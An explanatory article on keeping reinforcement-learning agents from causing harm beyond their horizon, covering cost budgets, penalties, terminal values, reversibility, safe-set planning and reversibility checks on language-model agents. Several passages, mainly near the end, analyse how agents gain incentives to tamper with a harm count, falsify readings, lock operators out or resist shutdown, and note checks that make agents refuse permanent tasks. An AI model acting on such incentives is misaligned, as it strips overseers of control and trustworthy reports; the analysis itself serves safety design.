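Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm separate from reward by giving each action a cost as well as a reward. The agent maximises its reward while keeping its costs within a limit. *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) studies a basic version in which the limit applies to the expected total cost of an episode. With a limit of 1, an agent could cause no harm in 99 episodes and 100 units in the next. Even if every episode causes exactly 1 unit of harm, a billion episodes cause a billion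 units.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard limit on cumulative cost also discounts later costs. A distant harm therefore uses little of the budget. Some methods set a hard limit instead. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020), an episode ends once its costs exceed the budget, but the next episode starts with a new budget.

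Brantley and colleagues also consider a single hard budget, B, for all K episodes. To leave a safety margin, their agent plans to use slightly less than B/K per episode on average. It can also skip an episode without using any of the budget. For a reservoir that tolerates 100 units over 1,000 episodes, each episode gets a little under 0.1 units.

Brantley and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the budget is larger than the total error the agent might make while learning, which grows roughly with the square root of K, the number of episodes. For a billion episodes, the square root is about 32,000, and the bound multiplies it by factors for the size of the task, so the guarantee can't cover a budget of 100 serious accidents. They also warn that an agent that learns by trial will sometimes break its limits, which may be acceptable for an advertising budget but not for prescribing drugs.

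Their agent runs its episodes one after another and keeps a record of them all. Many copies running at once would need shared records of the harm each has caused, a central count of the total, and some way to act on that count. Milosevic and colleagues show that an agent can't keep to an exact remaining budget if it sees only its current situation, so it must also see how much of the budget has been used.

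A penalty per unit of harm is simpler. Suppose the 1,000 releases have values spread evenly between 0 and 10 points for the agents that make them. If each release loses the agent 9 points, only about 100 are still worth making. No copy needs to know what the others are doing, and whoever keeps the count can raise the penalty if the total grows too fast. *Deep reinforcement learning for weakly coupled MDP's with continuous actions* (2024) uses this kind of penalty for many projects that share one pool of resources.

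That method keeps to the limit only on average over time. For a reservoir that fails above 100 units, the operators would have to aim below 100 and stop all releases when the count gets close to it. But calculating the best joint plan directly is far harder. With ten possible states per agent, 1,000 agents have 10^1,000 joint states, and *Capacity-Aware Planning and Scheduling in Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) notes that exact methods work for only a few dozen agents.

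### Whether a longer horizon would help

A longer objective horizon helps if one agent makes all 1,000 releases in sequence and remembers them. If the agent gives enough weight to losing the reservoir, it will stop after 100 releases. A longer horizon helps much less if 1,000 copies make one release each and see only their own runs. A copy's objective may cover the reservoir's condition over the next century, but the copy may still predict from its own run that one unit will do no harm. If it learns that all the others will release their waste, it can conclude that its own unit no longer matters.

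Such a copy has a reason to hold back if it expects the others to reason as it does, because it is then in effect choosing for all 1,000. It would still need to know how many copies there are and how much the reservoir tolerates. Without communication, identical copies could share the capacity only by deciding at random. If each releases its unit with probability 0.1, the total exceeds 100 nearly half the time. With probability 0.07, it does so less than once in 1,000 times, but about 30% of the capacity goes unused. *An Auction-based Coordination Strategy for Task-Constrained Multi-Agent Stochastic Planning with Submodular Rewards* (2022) describes the general problem, in which agents decide separately but affect one another, as NEXP-hard, which means that no method can solve every case quickly.

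An agent that considers only its next reward can do better than these far-sighted copies if it faces a 9-point penalty for releasing, because it must then weigh the value of its release against a number that reflects everyone's releases. Like an overseer's approval, the penalty covers only harms that someone can measure or foresee. A long-horizon agent that faces the same penalty would also limit its releases, but it would have an additional reason to tamper with the central count, since a lower penalty would benefit it in every later episode.

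## Can an agent be rewarded for the state in which it leaves the world?

To penalise each release into a reservoir, someone has to keep count of the releases. Designers could instead put a value on the reservoir itself. At midnight they would score the post-episode state, the condition in which the agent leaves the world, and add this *terminal value* to the day's rewards. The return becomes

R(t+1) + γ·R(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t−1)·R(T) + γ^(T−t)·V(S_T)

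where S_T is the state at the end of the episode and V(S_T) is its terminal value.

In the earlier dosing example, with γ at 1, a heavy dose late in the day is worth 2 points and a normal dose is worth 1, because the 3-point loss from clogging comes after midnight and so isn't counted. If V is 3 points lower whenever a dose is about to clog the filter, the heavy dose is worth −1 at any hour. This works only if the description of the final state reveals the coming damage. A filter can look normal at midnight and clog at four in the morning, so V may have to depend on a record of the day's doses as well as the current pressure.

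Researchers have tried several choices of V. They cover different harms, and they give the agent different things to control.

### The agent's own later reward

One obvious terminal value is the reward the agent would have gone on to collect if the episode had continued. Pardo and colleagues call their version partial-episode bootstrapping. ("Bootstrapping" here means updating one estimate from another.) When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it adjusts its estimate of the value of s toward

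- r, if the task itself has ended, for example because a robot has fallen over
- r + γ·v(s′) in every other case, including when a time limit cuts the episode short

A common mistake is to use r alone at a time limit too, which teaches the agent that nothing comes afterwards.

This changes the best policy in the Last Moment problem, where an agent with a clock would otherwise jump into the trap on its final step. An agent in the trap loses 1 point on every step, so at γ = 0.9 being there is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − …, or −10. Even on the last step, a jump is then worth 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, while staying put is worth 0, so the agent never jumps.

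But the estimate has to be accurate. An agent that enters the trap only on the last step never learns what happens there, so if its estimate for the trap starts at 0, the jump still looks worth 1 point. Experience inside the trap corrects this quickly. If each update replaces the old estimate completely, the trap's value goes from 0 to −1 to −1.9, and the jump's value falls from 1 to 0.1 to −0.71. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend starting training episodes from widely varied states.

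They tested the method on Hopper, the one-legged robot that dives just before its time limit. With partial-episode bootstrapping, Hopper trained on episodes of 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, an agent pushed a cube to a series of targets. It trained on episodes of 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, it reached far more targets than an agent trained in the standard way.

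An agent can therefore learn to act well for hours from episodes that last seconds. But this terminal value still leaves out harms that don't lower the agent's own later reward, such as damage to a river downstream, and discounting can give distant harms almost no weight. The agent's objective also effectively extends past midnight, since V includes later rewards as far as the discount factor allows.

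### Keeping other tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues wanted a terminal value that would cover damage nobody had thought to list. They reward the agent for leaving the world in a state from which it could carry out other tasks. The extra reward in state s is

β · D(s) · Σ F(i)·V_i(s)

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i. Each task is to reach some goal state, and V_i(s) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps that the best policy needs to get there. If no policy can reach the goal, V_i(s) is 0. D(s) is 1 in the final state and 1 − γ before that, so most of the reward can come at the end. The researchers set β, the weight of future tasks, as high as they could while still letting the agent finish its current one.

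Suppose the plant's next task is equally likely to be one that takes 10 steps with a clean filter or one that takes 20 steps and doesn't use the filter. At γ = 0.99, the average of the two values is about 0.86. An overdose that ruins the filter makes the first task impossible and lowers the average to 0.41. With β at 10, the agent loses about 4.5 points, more than the one point it gains from a heavy dose. If the overdose only dirties the filter, so that the first task takes 30 steps instead of 10, the agent loses about 0.8 points and still prefers the heavy dose.

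This reward can also lead an agent to interfere with other people. In one of the test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it. Once the person has eaten the sushi, no future task can involve it, so the agent takes it off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues show how easily this happens in an environment with just two states, where the first turns into the second for good unless the agent prevents it. The agent has a reason to interfere whenever

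F(first) > (1 − γ)·F(second)

At γ = 0.99, it would interfere even if the next task were 99 times as likely to need the second state.

To prevent this, they compare the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start of the episode. The agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the reference agent could also do it. When actions have predictable results, the credit is the smaller of the two agents' values. The reference agent lets the person eat the sushi, so the real agent gets no credit for saving it. The researchers prove that this removes every incentive to interfere when results are predictable.

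They tested the idea in small grid environments. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode:

| Extra reward | Takes the sushi | Breaks a vase | Traps a box in a corner | Traps boxes while collecting two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, without a reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
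| For future tasks, with a reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These agents calculated the values exactly, which is feasible only in tiny environments. When a neural network estimated the values instead, the agent with the reference still took the sushi in 5% of episodes, broke the vase in 12%, and trapped about one box in every two episodes of the coin task.

The method needs a sensible default, and Krakovna and colleagues leave open how to choose one. If doing nothing at a water plant means the pumps stop and the town loses its water, the agent loses no reward by causing the same outcome. V_i also assumes that whoever does the next task will act perfectly. An agent that leaves a valve leaking may lose almost no reward, because a perfect successor would close it at once, but a real one might not notice the leak.

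*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out a further weakness of such methods, which is that they protect the agent's own options. A robot that can climb stairs loses none of its options when it breaks a lift that other people need.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) wanted a coding assistant that would prioritize the programmer's options, leaving them with more control over what happened next. Using programs that people had written, they trained the assistant to continue a piece of code only as long as a language model could predict the continuation. The assistant therefore writes the routine parts and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred it to a standard assistant, and participants later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted from it. This is evidence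 that the assistant was useful, but the method doesn't directly measure the programmer's options, and the study didn't test for harm that appears after a session.

### A way back to the start

A narrower terminal value depends only on whether the agent can return to its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues note that this is the same as their method with a single future task, restoring that state.

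Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, used the idea to train robots that would rarely need a person to reset them. Their agent learns two policies together, one that does the task and one that earns reward for returning the world to its starting condition. Before taking an action, the agent checks the reset policy's Q-value for it. If the value is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over instead. When a successful reset earns 1 point and a failure earns 0, the Q-value is the probability that the reset will succeed.

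In a small grid, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. A simulated robot arm that could knock a puck out of its own reach eventually did as well as one trained the ordinary way, and needed half as many manual resets. On a simulated cliff, a running robot needed about a tenth as many and earned more reward, because it spent less time lying at the bottom.

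The agent still has to fall off the cliff, or make a similar mistake, before it can learn which actions to avoid. Eysenbach and colleagues also treat all failed resets as equally bad, whether the robot has misplaced a block or smashed a glass.

Being able to return to the start is also a poor guide when the task requires a permanent change. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette. Once the agent has broken an egg, it has lost its reward for reversibility, and it loses nothing more by setting the kitchen on fire. Similarly, their agents trapped boxes because collecting a coin had already made the starting state unreachable. At the water plant, every dose wears the membrane a little, so an exact return is impossible after the first dose.

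The starting state may also be the wrong target when other people are changing the same things as the agent. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, let an agent edit a text file, had a second writer change a different paragraph, and then undid the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A method that compared the three versions of the file removed only the agent's edit. Its target was the file as it would have been without the agent, rather than the starting state, which is similar to the comparison with a reference agent in Krakovna and colleagues' work.

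### Short plans with a safe ending

Control engineers have long faced a version of this problem. Many controllers plan a few steps ahead, carry out the first step or two, and then plan again. In *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain that such a controller may choose a plan that looks safe throughout but ends where an accident is unavoidable. Making the plan longer only moves the problem to the end of that plan. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a finite horizon alone never certifies safety for all later times.

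The usual solution is to require every plan to end in a *control-invariant set*. From any state in such a set, the controller can keep the system in the set, and therefore safe, forever.

Suppose the plant releases one unit of waste a day into a reservoir that tolerates 100 units and never clears, and each unit takes five days to arrive. An agent that plans one day ahead and checks only the reservoir keeps releasing waste until the level reaches 100, when about five more units are already in the pipe. If each plan must end with no more than 100 units in the reservoir and pipe together, the agent stops in time, even though it still plans only one day ahead. The rule works because the agent can stay within the limit from then on by releasing nothing.

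The general proof starts with a current plan that ends in the safe set. After the agent carries out the first step, the rest of the plan still leads into the set, where at least one action keeps the agent inside. Adding that action to the end gives a new plan of full length that also ends in the set. The agent therefore always has an acceptable plan, however short its horizon.

This proof assumes that the agent starts in the safe set, correctly predicts the results of its actions, and knows the set's exact boundary. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) explains that such sets are extremely hard to compute for complicated systems. Ending every plan at a standstill is easier, but it can rule out many useful plans. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the set for a robot arm and added a small margin for the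 network's errors.

The guarantee also requires a strict rule that every plan must end inside the set. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes controllers that replace this rule with a heavy penalty for ending outside the set, so that they can continue when they find no acceptable plan. It notes that these controllers lose the guarantee. A terminal value in an agent's return is a penalty of this kind, so a large enough gain during the episode can outweigh it.

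### A comparison of planning horizons

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine a strict rule with a terminal value. Their agent chooses each action as follows:

1. A learned policy proposes an action, and the agent simulates the result.
2. If a simple backup policy, such as braking, could bring the agent from there to a safe stop within a fixed number of steps, the agent takes the action.
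3. Otherwise, a planner looks for the best sequence of n steps, counting the rewards along the way plus γⁿ times the Q-value at the end. It considers only sequences in which a safe stop remains possible throughout.
4. If the planner finds no such sequence, the backup policy takes over.

The check on safe stops keeps the agent safe, and the Q-value helps it make progress on tasks much longer than the plan.

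In the hardest test, an agent had to pass through moving gaps in two thick, rotating walls. An older method that went straight to the backup policy overrode the learned policy about 240 times per episode and earned an average return of −0.9. A method with a five-step planner overrode it 24 times per episode and earned an average return of 13.0.

The researchers then compared planning horizons of one, five and nine steps on this task. The one-step agent earned much less and needed many more interventions. The nine-step agent learned faster than the five-step agent, but both eventually performed equally well. The safety guarantee was the same for all three because it doesn't depend on the length of the plan.

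The method needs a perfect simulator of a deterministic environment, and someone has to specify which states are unsafe. Specifying them is fairly easy for collisions with walls, but a river that slowly loses its fish may have no clear boundary between safe and unsafe states.

### Language-model agents and actions they can't undo

Developers of language-model agents have mostly applied these ideas as tests or checks on single actions. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied such agents' side effects at the evaluation stage. *Planarian* (2026) argues that running an agent safely requires a way to roll back its changes to files and databases after a mistake.

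Some changes cannot be undone, so Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' tools into five classes, from those with no effect to those with irreversible effects. By their definition, an agent can fully restore an earlier state only if it has a complete record of that state and the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Of the 536 tools they classified, 62% had no effect and 21% had irreversible effects. These labels are uncertain, since a reviewer who rated 148 of the tools with AI help agreed with the labels for only 75.

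*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) blocks an action if it can't find a sequence of other actions that would reverse the action's effects well enough. The researchers listed by hand which tools can undo which others, then tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points, but the strongest model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. One possible reason is that customers often want something permanent done, and an agent that refuses fails the task. The scores don't measure how much harm the checks prevented.

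*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) comes closer to the safe sets of control theory. It trains a safety monitor together with a fallback policy for language models that drive a simulated car, so that the monitor steps in while the fallback policy can still prevent a crash. An ordinary safety filter did not reliably detect the danger early enough.

Designers can also penalise harmful steps directly. *RLVP* (2026) rewards the final result and penalises steps such as changing something before reading it. On one benchmark that the model could rarely solve, the penalties reduced harmful actions about sixfold without clearly lowering the success rate. Such penalties need a rule for each kind of harmful step, but they don't make the agent's score depend on the state it leaves behind.

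### The incentive to control the final state

Farquhar and colleagues' test for incentives implies that an agent with a hard limit at midnight and no terminal value has no reason to control the filter's condition at midnight, unless that condition affects the day's rewards. A terminal value gives the agent a reason to protect the filter, but also a reason to stop anyone else from changing it or to falsify the reading that determines the agent's score.

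The strength of this incentive depends on how V is defined. Suppose the plant agent can lock the operators out of the controls in the evening, which loses the agent 1 point but makes accidental damage before midnight less likely. If V rises steadily with the filter's condition, and the lock raises V's expected value by 3 points, the agent locks the operators out. If V depends only on whether the filter is above a minimum standard, the agent gains nothing from the lock when the filter is certain to pass anyway, but would have a reason to use it if the filter were close to the minimum.

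| Terminal value | What people must specify | What the agent gains by controlling |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own later reward | The reward; the agent learns the estimate | Anything that raises later reward, which can include money, access and staying switched on |
| Ability to do future tasks | The likely tasks | Its own options, even at other people's expense |
| The same, with a reference agent | The likely tasks and a default policy | Its own options, but only up to what the default would have left it |
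| Ability to return to the start | The starting state and what counts as a return | A way back, which may mean preventing or undoing other people's changes |
| A safe final state | The unsafe states, and usually an accurate model | Staying inside the safe set, with nothing to gain beyond that |

A V that estimates the agent's own later reward comes closest to restoring the incentives that a short horizon was meant to remove, because an accurate estimate is higher when the agent has money or access it can use next year.

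A reference agent removes much of this incentive, because the real agent earns nothing for having more options than the reference agent would have. If the operators had always planned to switch the agent off at six o'clock, the reference agent would lose its options too, and the real agent would gain nothing by resisting. But suppose they decide to switch it off because of something it did that afternoon. The reference agent did nothing and is still running, so the real agent would lose reward by being shut down and has a reason to stop them.

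When the designers finalize the score also matters. If the operators revise it a month later, after inspecting the filter, they can catch harms that a midnight assessment missed. But the agent then has a reason to influence what happens during that month, including the inspection.

Rewarding a safe final state restores the least incentive, but it protects only against damage that someone has defined in advance. The plant's designers could set limits for the filter and the reservoir, where they know what counts as damage, and rely on an overseer's approval for other effects. Neither the limits nor the overseer would protect the river from a chemical not yet known to be harmful.
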